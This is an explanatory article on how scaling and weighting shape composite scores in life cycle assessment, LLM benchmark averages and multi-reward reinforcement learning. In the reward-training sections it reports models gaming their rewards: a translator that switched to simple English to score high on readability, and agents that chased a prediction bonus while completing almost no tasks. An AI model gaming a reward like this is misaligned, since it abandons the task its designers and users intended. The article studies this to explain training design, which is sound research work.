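The solar result fits a wider pattern. *Interpretation of comparative LCAs* (Prado, Wender and Seager, 2017) had already examined the same five technologies, along with ten regional electricity mixes in the United States, five lightweight concrete blocks and five kinds of paper pulp. With the CML references, marine ecotoxicity dominated all four comparisons. With TRACI, a method from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the largest categories were always cancer, other human toxicity and ecotoxicity. The ReCiPe references mostly highlighted toxicity and eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients. Published studies of diapers, packing tape and thermal insulation showed the same pattern with CML, but studies of soil remediation and a dyeing technology did not.

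The 2017 paper also describes a much larger test by White and Carty, who in 2010 normalised 800 processes from the LCA database Ecoinvent. Each set of references highlighted the same few categories whatever the process. CML's highlighted marine ecotoxicity and, to a lesser extent, freshwater ecotoxicity, while TRACI's highlighted human toxicity and ecotoxicity on land. Marine ecotoxicity is unlikely to be the main environmental problem with nearly everything people make. Incomplete references are a likelier explanation for these results, and may also explain why marine ecotoxicity was so prominent in Dong and Ng's midpoint scores for building materials.

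Newer references have less of this problem. De Laurentiis and colleagues scored 144 products using a weighted sum and five sets of references, once with equal weights and once with the EU's. In a closer look at five of the products, the order of the categories depended more on the product than on the references, except with the set that covered only 78 substances. The weights had less influence than the references, but in 12 of 25 combinations of product and references, the categories' shares of the score under the two sets of weights had a correlation below 0.75. These results concern the order of categories within a product, not the order of competing products, so they do not refute the solar study, but they suggest that the extreme dominance of one category came largely from poor data.

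The reference data in the EU method still need work. According to the European Commission, they come from an inventory for 2010 that relies heavily on EU statistics. Where only EU figures exist, the method scales them up to the world by GDP. In 2025 the Commission proposed updating the inventory and keeping a global reference.

### Weights that fit one scale can fail on another

Internal references need no regional totals, because all the data come from the options themselves. But they cause problems when the analyst applies general-purpose weights, a practice that was common in North America when Norris (2001) criticised it in *The requirement for congruence in normalisation*. Norris requires weights to be congruent with the normalisation, meaning that they refer to the same units. An analyst who uses an internal reference therefore has to set new weights for each case.

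In an invented example, a panel decides that a person-year of climate impact and a person-year of water use are equally bad, so it gives each a weight of one half. Impacts are in millionths of a person-year, and lower scores are better.

| Product | Climate | Water | External score | Divided by the worst, A and B only | Divided by the worst, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 51.0 | **0.83** | 0.53 |
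| B | 80 | 3 | **41.5** | 0.90 | **0.45** |
| C | 90 | 30 | 60.0 | – | 0.95 |

B causes 20 units less climate impact than A and 1 unit more water use. The panel thinks a unit of climate impact is as bad as a unit of water use, so B is clearly better, and the external score ranks it first. Dividing each metric by its worst result ranks A first, because A's 100 units of climate impact and B's 3 units of water use both become 1. The two amounts then count equally, although nobody on the panel thought they were equally bad.

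If $R_i$ is the external reference and $r_i$ the internal one, the error is easy to correct:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \frac{x_i}{R_i} = \sum_i \left( w_i \frac{r_i}{R_i} \right) \frac{x_i}{r_i}$$

The analyst multiplies each weight by $r_i/R_i$. In the comparison of A and B, the weights become 97% for climate and 3% for water, and B ranks first again. But the corrected ranking is the same as the external one, and the analyst needs the external references to calculate it.

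Product C is worse than B on both counts, but adding it still reverses the order of A and B, because its heavy water use stretches the water scale and nearly erases A's advantage there. The external scores of A and B stay the same whichever products join the comparison. They also show absolute size, which Norris considers an added benefit. Here they show that the water use of A and B is small compared with their climate impact. Pizzol and colleagues point out that external references also help catch mistakes. If wearing a T-shirt once came out at a thousand person-years, the analyst would know something had gone wrong.

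Critics reply that the trouble goes beyond poor data. Cucurachi, Seager and Prado (2017), in *Normalization in Comparative Life Cycle Assessment to Support Environmental Decision Making*, argue that even perfect references could hide trade-offs. The 2017 paper on four comparisons gives an example: if two products deplete the ozone layer equally, ozone is irrelevant to the choice between them, however large the normalised figure. This is a good objection to treating the largest category as the most important one. It has less force against the ranking, because the difference between two weighted sums is

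$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i w_i \frac{x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}}{R_i}$$

and whatever the products have in common cancels out. But the weighted sum does ignore whether a difference is larger than the uncertainty in the data, which outranking takes into account.

### When one benchmark outweighs two

Most benchmark scores are already percentages, so it is tempting to average them as they are. But if models' results span 4 points on one test and 40 on another, the test with the wide spread has far more influence on the order. Consider three invented models:

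| Model | Reading | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 92 | 40 |
| Q | 86 | 88 | 60 |
| R | 88 | 89 | 20 |

P is the best of the three at reading and maths, but whether it ranks first overall depends on the scale. The calculations below assume that reading and maths are four-option multiple-choice tests, and that people score 95 on each and 80 on coding.

| Method | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
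| Mean of raw percentages | 74.0 | **78.0** | 65.7 |
| Mean after correcting for guessing | 72.0 | **75.1** | 63.1 |
| Mean relative to people | 79.5 | **84.0** | 68.8 |
| Mean after dividing by the best model | 88.9 | **97.1** | 76.0 |
| Geometric mean | 69.2 | **76.9** | 53.9 |
| Mean after min-max rescaling | **83.3** | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Mean z-score | **0.87** | −0.33 | −0.54 |

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares training datasets using scores corrected for guessing. The corrected score is $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where $s$ is the raw score and $b$ is the expected score from random guessing, so 25% on a four-option test becomes 0. The correction also changes the tests' implicit weights, because a raw point becomes 1.33 points on a four-option test and 2 points on a two-option test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, adopted this scale for its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024 and called the result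 a "fairer average" in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. There is no consensus that the corrected scale is better. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) applied three methods of choosing a test set-up to small models early in training, and there was no language in which all three favoured the correction.

A human-relative score, $(s-b)/(h-b)$, replaces the perfect score in the denominator with a human score, $h$. Like a regional total, this external reference can go wrong. If people score only 30% on a hard four-option test, a model with 75% gets a human-relative score of 10, enough to outweigh many other benchmarks. Choosing the upper limit is difficult more generally, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes about the similar scale used by the benchmark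 suite BIG-bench.

*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian language model, divides each result by the best model's and states that each benchmark then contributes equally. This is wrong, because the division gives every benchmark the same maximum but leaves the spreads unequal. In the example, Q's deficits against P shrink to 0.04 on both reading and maths, while its lead on coding is 0.33.

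The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root. Its attraction is that the references drop out of the ranking:

$$\left( \prod_i \frac{x_i}{r_i} \right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left( \prod_i x_i \right)^{1/n}}{\left( \prod_i r_i \right)^{1/n}}$$

With a geometric mean, dividing by human scores or by the best model's scores cannot change the ranking, because the denominator on the right is the same for every model. Subtracting the guessing rate can still change it. The geometric mean treats equal ratios as equal gains, so going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. A single zero also makes the whole score zero.

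Only the last two methods in the table, min-max rescaling and z-scores, put P first. Min-max rescaling gives every test the same range. A z-score, as used in *ScoringBench* (2026), subtracts the models' mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every test the same standard deviation. With either method, P's two small leads count for more than Q's large one, but a small lead may be luck. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers 90% correctly in the long run will typically score about 3 points above or below that. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that min-max scaling may exaggerate such small differences.

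Both methods also depend on which models are in the table. Adding a weak fourth model that scores 50 on reading, 50 on maths and 40 on coding shrinks P's leads on the new scales and moves Q into first place under both methods, even though Q's raw scores have not changed. Under min-max rescaling, Q now has 93.5 and P still has 83.3.

Sometimes the choice of scale hardly changes the ranking. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks instead of models, uses a constant of 1.25 to rescale benchmarks that have no maximum score. Other values of the constant gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9978, but only six of the benchmarks had no maximum score.

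If Q's 20-point lead on coding means that users get many more working programs, the raw mean is reasonable and P's small leads should not cancel it. If the coding test has a wide spread only because its marking is strict, the case for equalising the spreads is stronger. An evaluator can do that without changing the scale each time a new model is added. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets 0 at the score of a model that the developers want to match or exceed and 1 at the score of a stronger target model. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1, and the developers compare combined scores directly only if they used the same two reference models.

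## How does the scaling of rewards change what a model learns?

When developers add several rewards together, the spread of each reward helps decide what the model learns, much as the spread of benchmark scores helps decide which model tops a leaderboard. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from a 2024 paper on the model DeepSeekMath. It computes advantages within a group of answers to the same question, often between 4 and 32. When there are several rewards, the algorithm first adds them up for each answer, then subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread:

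$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad R_j = \sum_i r_{i,j}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is reward $i$ for answer $j$, $R_j$ is the answer's total and $A_j$ is its advantage. If four answers have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

This internal normalisation keeps the updates at a similar size whatever units the rewards use. But it divides every total in the group by the same number, so it cannot correct an imbalance between the rewards that make up each total.

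### Why the reward with the widest spread wins

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves a correlation unchanged, so a reward correlates with the advantage exactly as it does with the total:

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} \text{Cov}(r_i, r_k)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}$$

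If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and only $\sigma_i/\sigma_R$ remains. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their variances add, so $\sigma_R = \sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$, and their correlations with the total reward are 0.20 and 0.98. The model trains almost as if the first reward did not exist. Only the spread matters here, so a reward that gives every answer 100 points has no effect on the advantage.

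The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each reward before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{r_{i,j} - \bar{r}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Every term now has a standard deviation of 1, so two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with the advantage.

### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimates how well a translation matches a reference. The other, jReadability, scores how easy the Japanese is to read. As a check that the models were not training on, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

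| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by $\sigma_R$ | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually all Japanese. It "translated" one sentence into simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The other two models did better. GRPO still traded accuracy for readability in both, but their win rates rose to 53.0% and 66.0%, compared with 88.8% and 76.8% with MO-GRPO.

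Scaling was only part of the problem. The readability score also rewarded English text, which should have scored nothing. A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, separates the two causes. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Scaling made little difference once the researchers added a large penalty for the wrong language. The shares fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%.

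In another test, the researchers took each reward's mean and standard deviation from a 2021 dataset and kept them fixed. This also prevented the collapse, and translation quality was only slightly lower than with MO-GRPO. They concluded that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. Fixed values work like the external references in LCA and share their weakness. Other translation datasets have different statistics, so using the same values there can make learning unstable.

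### The same advantage for different results

Four months later, a team at NVIDIA proposed almost the same remedy for a different reason. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it earned one more reward than the other answer or two more:

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
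|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions, so that the updates do not grow as designers add rewards. The table leaves out this last step.

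GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. In another of the paper's examples, two answers earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so all three have a total of 1. Each answer's two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give these answers non-zero advantages.

The team compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, where a model has to write correctly formatted requests to other software. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Without the division in GRPO, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

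On mathematics problems, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, and was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. Much of its advantage came from avoiding a drop in accuracy during training. On the AIME competition problems, the smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers that were over-long fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

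On coding tasks with two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more of the tests than models trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two groups passed about the same number of tests, but the GDPO models had fewer errors and fewer over-long answers. Overall, GDPO did better than GRPO in these experiments, though by less than the paper's claim of consistent superiority suggests.

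### Why a smaller weight may not help

In the mathematics runs, the models quickly learned to write short answers and at first got more of them wrong. To give correctness more relative weight, Liu and colleagues kept its weight at 1 and lowered the length weight to 0.75 and then 0.5. These changes moved the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the length weight to 0.25.

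They then paid the length reward only for correct answers, which changed the totals as follows:

| Answer | Length reward always paid | Length reward paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

A wrong short answer no longer earns the same total reward as a correct long one. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but this was the trade of brevity for accuracy that the designers wanted. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy only to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. After this change, lowering the length weight had a steady effect under both methods.

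Simple algebra explains part of this. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, as often happens with hard questions. Only the length reward $s$ then varies. If its weight is $\lambda$, GRPO gives

$$A_j = \frac{\lambda (s_j - \bar{s})}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and the weight cancels. However small the designer makes it, the model gets a full-sized push towards short wrong answers. If the length reward is conditional on correctness, every answer in the group gets zero and there is no push. In GDPO the weight comes after the division and does not cancel this way, so the algebra does not explain why small changes in weight had so little effect there too.

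In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained AI agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with 10 points for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The extra reward depended on how much the prediction improved from one step to the next, multiplied by 0.1. Agents trained with GRPO ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Cutting the multiplier to 0.01 did not help. Removing only GRPO's division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

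Removing the division therefore fixed the training of Wang's agents but left Liu and colleagues' tool-calling model unable to learn the format. This may be because the smaller reward had a different purpose in each case. The designers of the tool-calling model wanted it to learn the format, and the format reward was too weak without the division. Wang's prediction reward was only meant to help the agents learn the task, and the division made it too strong. A formula based only on a reward's spread cannot distinguish these cases.

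### What equal influence costs

Normalising each reward separately replaces one set of trade-offs between rewards with another. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question. Correctness is 0 or 1, and a judge model's style scores are either 0.80 or 0.90. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.05 for style.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised separately |
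|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | −1.09 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |

If the algorithm sums the rewards before normalising, correctness determines nearly all of the advantage. Correctness has a correlation of 0.995 with the advantage, and style has a correlation of 0.10. Normalising each reward separately raises the correlation for style to 0.71, and a correct answer in plain style then gets the same advantage as a wrong answer that scores 0.10 higher on style. The designer may want this if those style differences are real and important. But if they are noise in the judge's scores, noise now accounts for half the variance of the advantage, up from 1%.

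More generally, a one-point change in reward $i$ is worth about $w_i/\sigma_i$. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives this ratio, with a correction for each answer's effect on its group's mean and standard deviation. In the example, a point of style is worth ten points of correctness. The designer could restore the original rate by giving style a weight of 0.1. But if the style scores on another question had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same weight would make a point of style worth a tenth of a point of correctness. Because the units change with every question, the designer cannot follow Norris's rule that weights must refer to fixed units.

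The exchange rate also changes as the model improves. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share $p$ of the answers earn, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gap between earning and missing the reward is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ after normalisation. If 8 answers in a group of 16 are correct and 8 have the right format, both gaps are 2. If later in training 15 have the right format and 8 are still correct, the format gap grows to 4.1. If the one badly formatted answer is correct, its advantage is then −2.9, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.7. The two would tie if the rewards were added without normalising each one first. Once all 16 answers have the right format, the format reward has no effect.

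Rewards can level off in an order a designer might not expect. *SAW* (2026) reports that in a tool-calling run with equal weights, correctness soon stopped improving while format kept changing. It proposes weights that follow each reward's variability during training.

When a reward hardly varies within a group, dividing by its standard deviation magnifies whatever variation is left. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward: the lower limit on noise in the training update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Programmers usually add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents this as the protection against nearly constant rewards. But in Wang's software $\epsilon$ was one millionth, far too small to limit the magnification when a reward's standard deviation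 is 0.05.

Giving rewards equal influence is also a value judgement, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it can be wrong when one objective, such as safety, matters more than another, or when one reward is less reliable. In one of their tests, a reward for answer quality conflicted with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this right when both rewards matter, but a designer who cares mainly about quality would prefer GRPO's result.

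### What researchers tried next

Several groups have since found separate normalisation useful. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that write several tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. Normalising the rewards separately produced fewer ties between answers and steadier training. They also discarded questions where every answer was wrong, because the speed reward would otherwise have dominated training. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training on either faithfulness to the prompt or human preference alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. GDPO is now a setting in TRL, a widely used training library, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

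*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Verma trained an agent to search for information, with five rewards covering things such as accuracy, use of evidence and cost. Four versions of separate normalisation all did worse than a single reward that counted good behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma attributes this to correlated rewards whose separate signals partly cancelled, since an agent that searches thoroughly finds better evidence but also spends more. The results are weak evidence against GDPO itself because they come from one person's runs with home-made variants, one of which ran out of memory.

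The published comparisons disagree more sharply. Jiang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with rewards for correctness and length, as did Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. Each group proposed its own replacement for GDPO. The table gives average accuracy for one model from each paper, with Jiang and colleagues' results in the first column.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
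|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 47.8% |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 39.0% | 33.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| SA-MRPO | – | 49.9% |

GDPO did far worse than a plain sum in one paper and far better in the other. DVAO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, beat GDPO in their tests but lost to it in the other paper. Each paper's own method came first in its tests. Jiang and colleagues got 38.8% with separate normalisation but no final batch step, so the batch step seems to have caused the collapse in their runs. But Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it. The results probably depend heavily on the model, the length limit and the training settings, and they don't establish which method is best.

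DVAO multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation, which cancels the division:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{i,j} - \bar{r}_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i}$$

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO with weights, so it restores the designer's original exchange rates and changes only the size of the update, which is never larger than GRPO's. In the example with four answers, the advantages become 0.82, 1.00, −1.00 and −0.82, so they again depend almost entirely on correctness. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) also keep GRPO's numerator, but compute the denominator from the correlations between rewards. They trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. At every size, CorrGRPO beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

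SA-MRPO, from Wang and colleagues, keeps the separate normalisation but reduces the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\,(1 - s_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_i$ is the average reward as a share of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reduction. In the example with 16 answers, if the whole batch has the same averages and $\gamma$ is 1, format's weight falls to 0.06 and correctness's to 0.5. The correct but badly formatted answer moves from −2.9 to about 0.3 before the final batch step, while the wrong answers stay negative. In the table, SA-MRPO was the only method to improve on the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and it cut the average answer from 2,212 tokens to 856. GDPO cut it to 487, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from how many tokens each method left for reasoning. The adjustment assumes that a reward far below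 its maximum still has room to improve, which is false if the maximum is unreachable.

Other proposals deal with conflicts between rewards. *GD²PO* (2026) drops answers whose rewards conflict strongly, and *GPDPO* (2026) adds comparisons in which one answer Pareto-dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Both limit how often the algorithm must trade one reward against another. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still a form of "implicit reward weighting", in which conflicting preferences interfere with one another.

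Conditional rewards have held up better than any single normalisation formula, but they work only when the designer can say which objective comes first. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines conditional rewards with normalisation to train a system that decides which language model should handle a question. The system earns the side rewards, including those for format and for using few model calls, only if the answer is accurate enough, and the algorithm then normalises each reward separately. The system answered 48.1% of questions correctly across seven datasets, compared with 41.4% for an earlier system that also used reinforcement learning. But the method also gives more weight to questions whose answers vary widely in total reward, which restores some of the information about spread that the normalisation removed.

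## How do panels, surveys, targets and prices produce weights?

After metrics are put on a common scale, someone still has to choose how much each one counts. LCA specialists have tried several ways of choosing these weights. *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint* (Sala, Cerutti and Pant, 2018), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reviews them and proposes weights for the EU method.

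### Where a weight can come from

In a panel, people give their opinions and an analyst turns them into numbers. Typically, each person gives 100 points to the problem that worries them most and scores the others relative to it. If problem $i$ has an average score of $p_i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}$$

The panel may consist of experts, as it did for Eco-indicator 99, or ordinary citizens. The main objection to using panels is that the answers depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the questions.

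Other methods compare the present situation with a target:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{current impact}}{\text{target impact}}$$

In 2010 the EU's climate impact was 4.60 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and its binding policies implied 3.95 billion tonnes by 2020. Dividing the first figure by the second gives climate change a weight of 1.16. Water use had no binding target and gets 1.00, but if the analyst also counts a non-binding target, its weight rises to 6.38. These weights measure how ambitious lawmakers were, which may have little to do with harm. Some researchers instead use planetary boundaries, scientific estimates of how much pressure the Earth can absorb, but these do not cover human health or resources in the same way.

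Monetary valuation replaces weights with prices. The score is $\sum_i p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the price of one unit of impact $i$, and there is no need to normalise. In Stepwise, a method developed by the Danish LCA consultant Bo Weidema, a kilogram of CO2 equivalent costs about 8 cents in 2003 euros. One use of the T-shirt would then cost 1.6 cents in climate damage. Some prices come from markets and others from surveys, in which people might be asked how much extra tax they would pay to prevent a hundred early deaths from air pollution. According to the Joint Research Centre's *LCIA Evaluation of weighting methods in EU27*, economists have estimated willingness to pay mainly for the health effects of air pollution and the consequences of greenhouse gases. Critics object that people may not pay what they say they would, and that putting a price on human life is ethically questionable. Coverage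 is also a problem, since Stepwise had prices for only nine of the EU's 16 impact categories and the other priced sets had fewer.

An analyst can also average several sets of weights:

$$w_i = \sum_k a_k\, w_{i,k}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of impact $i$ in set $k$, and $a_k$ is the share given to that set. Faults in any of the sets carry over into the average, and someone has to choose the shares.

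The simplest option is to give each of $n$ categories a weight of $1/n$, as the EU did in its pilot studies. A problem's total weight then depends on how many categories the designer creates for it, so this option is less neutral than it looks. A carbon footprint is more extreme because it gives climate change all the weight.

These methods produce very different weights. The table shows the weights, in per cent, for five of the 16 categories in the sets that Sala and colleagues compared. The damage-model column comes from a 2015 proposal by Tommie Ponsioen and Mark Goedkoop, who used endpoint models to estimate the harm done by a region's yearly total in each category. The last column shows the weights from the EU's own exercise.

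| Impact | Equal weights | EU policy targets | Planetary boundaries | Damage model | EU panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6.3 | 6.7 | 25 | 44.3 | 12.9 |
| Land use | 6.3 | 5.8 | 25 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
| Particulate matter | 6.3 | 7.0 | – | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Ionising radiation | 6.3 | 5.8 | – | 0.27 | 5.7 |
| Summer smog | 6.3 | 7.4 | 34 | 0.004 | 4.8 |

The 34% for smog surprised the JRC researchers, who noted that it seemed to be under investigation. The policy targets give almost the same result as equal weights because few of the targets required large cuts.

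In a show of hands on how to set weights at a Brussels workshop in November 2015, 20 people supported planetary boundaries, 12 supported money values and six supported panels. The JRC still chose panels because it considered the boundaries too incomplete and the prices and damage models not yet reliable enough.

### Three groups score the impacts

A team led by the London School of Economics surveyed 2,400 members of the public online, 400 each in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, and adjusted the results for each country's population. Respondents chose the most important of three areas (human health, the natural environment and natural resources), gave it 100 points, and scored the other two relative to it. They then scored the midpoints under their first choice in the same way, followed by those under one of the other two areas, picked at random. The descriptions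 were short, such as "Radiation that increases risk of cancer" for ionising radiation.

A similar survey with longer descriptions went to LCA experts, and 518 people in 48 countries responded. The JRC recruited them through its own contacts, so they may not represent the profession.

The public put human health first, with an average of 88 points, ahead of the environment with 73 and resources with 67. The experts put the environment first with 87 points, followed by health with 82 and resources with 70. Among seven threats to health, the experts ranked particulate matter (the fine particles in polluted air) second, while the public ranked it fifth.

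To get a midpoint's weight, the researchers combined the scores from both steps:

$$w_i = \sum_e \frac{E_e}{\sum_f E_f} \cdot \frac{m_{i,e}}{\sum_k m_{k,e}}$$

$E_e$ is the average score of area $e$, and $m_{i,e}$ is the average score of midpoint $i$ within that area. Climate change appeared in all three areas' lists. In the public survey, it received 14.4% of the points for health impacts, and health received 38.5% of the points for the three areas, so the health list contributed 14.4% × 38.5% = 5.5% to its weight. The environment list added 4.6% and the resources list 5.9%, for a total weight of 16.0%.

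The JRC used a different procedure for specialists in environmental impacts, who returned 84 spreadsheets after two online seminars, although 40 of them had not attended either. The spreadsheets rated each impact on seven criteria: how far it spreads, how long it lasts, how hard it is to reverse, how it compares with a planetary boundary, and how severely it affects health, ecosystems and resources. Each criterion had six levels, with scores up to 100. The specialists also scored the importance of each criterion. The weights then follow from

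$$w_i = \frac{\sum_c g_c\, s_{i,c}}{\sum_k \sum_c g_c\, s_{k,c}}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of impact $i$ on criterion $c$ and $g_c$ is the importance of that criterion.

The JRC had already filled in a level for every impact and criterion, based on the scientific literature, and asked the specialists to confirm or change it. One participant complained that this decided much of the result in advance. The specialists made some large changes, such as raising the severity of climate change for ecosystems from the JRC's 40 to an average of 63. But on five of the seven criteria, their average score for climate change was within 7 points of the JRC's starting value.

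| Impact | Public | LCA experts | Impact specialists | Average in thirds | Average 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 16.0% | 17.5% | 9.0% | 14.2% | 12.9% |
| Water use | 9.4% | 12.0% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Land use | 9.7% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| Eutrophication, all kinds | 11.6% | 12.0% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Toxicity, cancer | 7.2% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Ionising radiation | 5.1% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
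| Particulate matter | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

### Did the specialists care less about climate change?

The specialists' weight for climate change is about half that of the other groups, largely because the two procedures differ. The gap therefore does not mean that the specialists thought climate change was half as important. None of the three groups gave any other single impact category a higher weight.

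In the surveys, climate change received points from three lists, while most other impacts appeared in only one. If the researchers had listed it only under the natural environment, the same public scores would have given it a weight of 4.6%. Listing it three times is reasonable because a warmer climate harms people, ecosystems and resources. But its weight also depended on the length of each list. The resources list had five items and the health list had seven, so climate change gained more weight from resources than from health, even though the public cared much more about health.

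The specialists' procedure pushed the weights closer together. An impact that scored high on some criteria and low on others ended up near the middle, since each criterion counted for a similar share of the total, between 12% and 16%. Even if every specialist had given climate change 100 on all seven criteria and left the other scores alone, its weight would have been only 11.9%, well below its weight in either survey.

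Sala and colleagues then had to merge the three sets of weights. Counting each group as a third would have given climate change 14.2%. They instead treated the two surveys as one method and the spreadsheets as another, and gave each method half, which lowered the figure to 12.9%. When they asked for comments on how to combine the groups, respondents disagreed. Some wanted to leave out the public because "Science is not participative", while another wanted only the public, arguing that experts should measure impacts and leave the trade-offs to others. The JRC kept the 50:50 split.

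A final adjustment for the reliability of each impact's data raised climate change to the 21% used to score the T-shirt.

### One problem or three?

The EU method divides eutrophication into three categories, for land, fresh water and the sea. In the surveys, the public gave the three a combined 11.6% of the weight, and the LCA experts gave them 12.0%. The specialists' spreadsheet had a single row for eutrophication. They gave it 6.4%, which the JRC then divided equally among the three categories.

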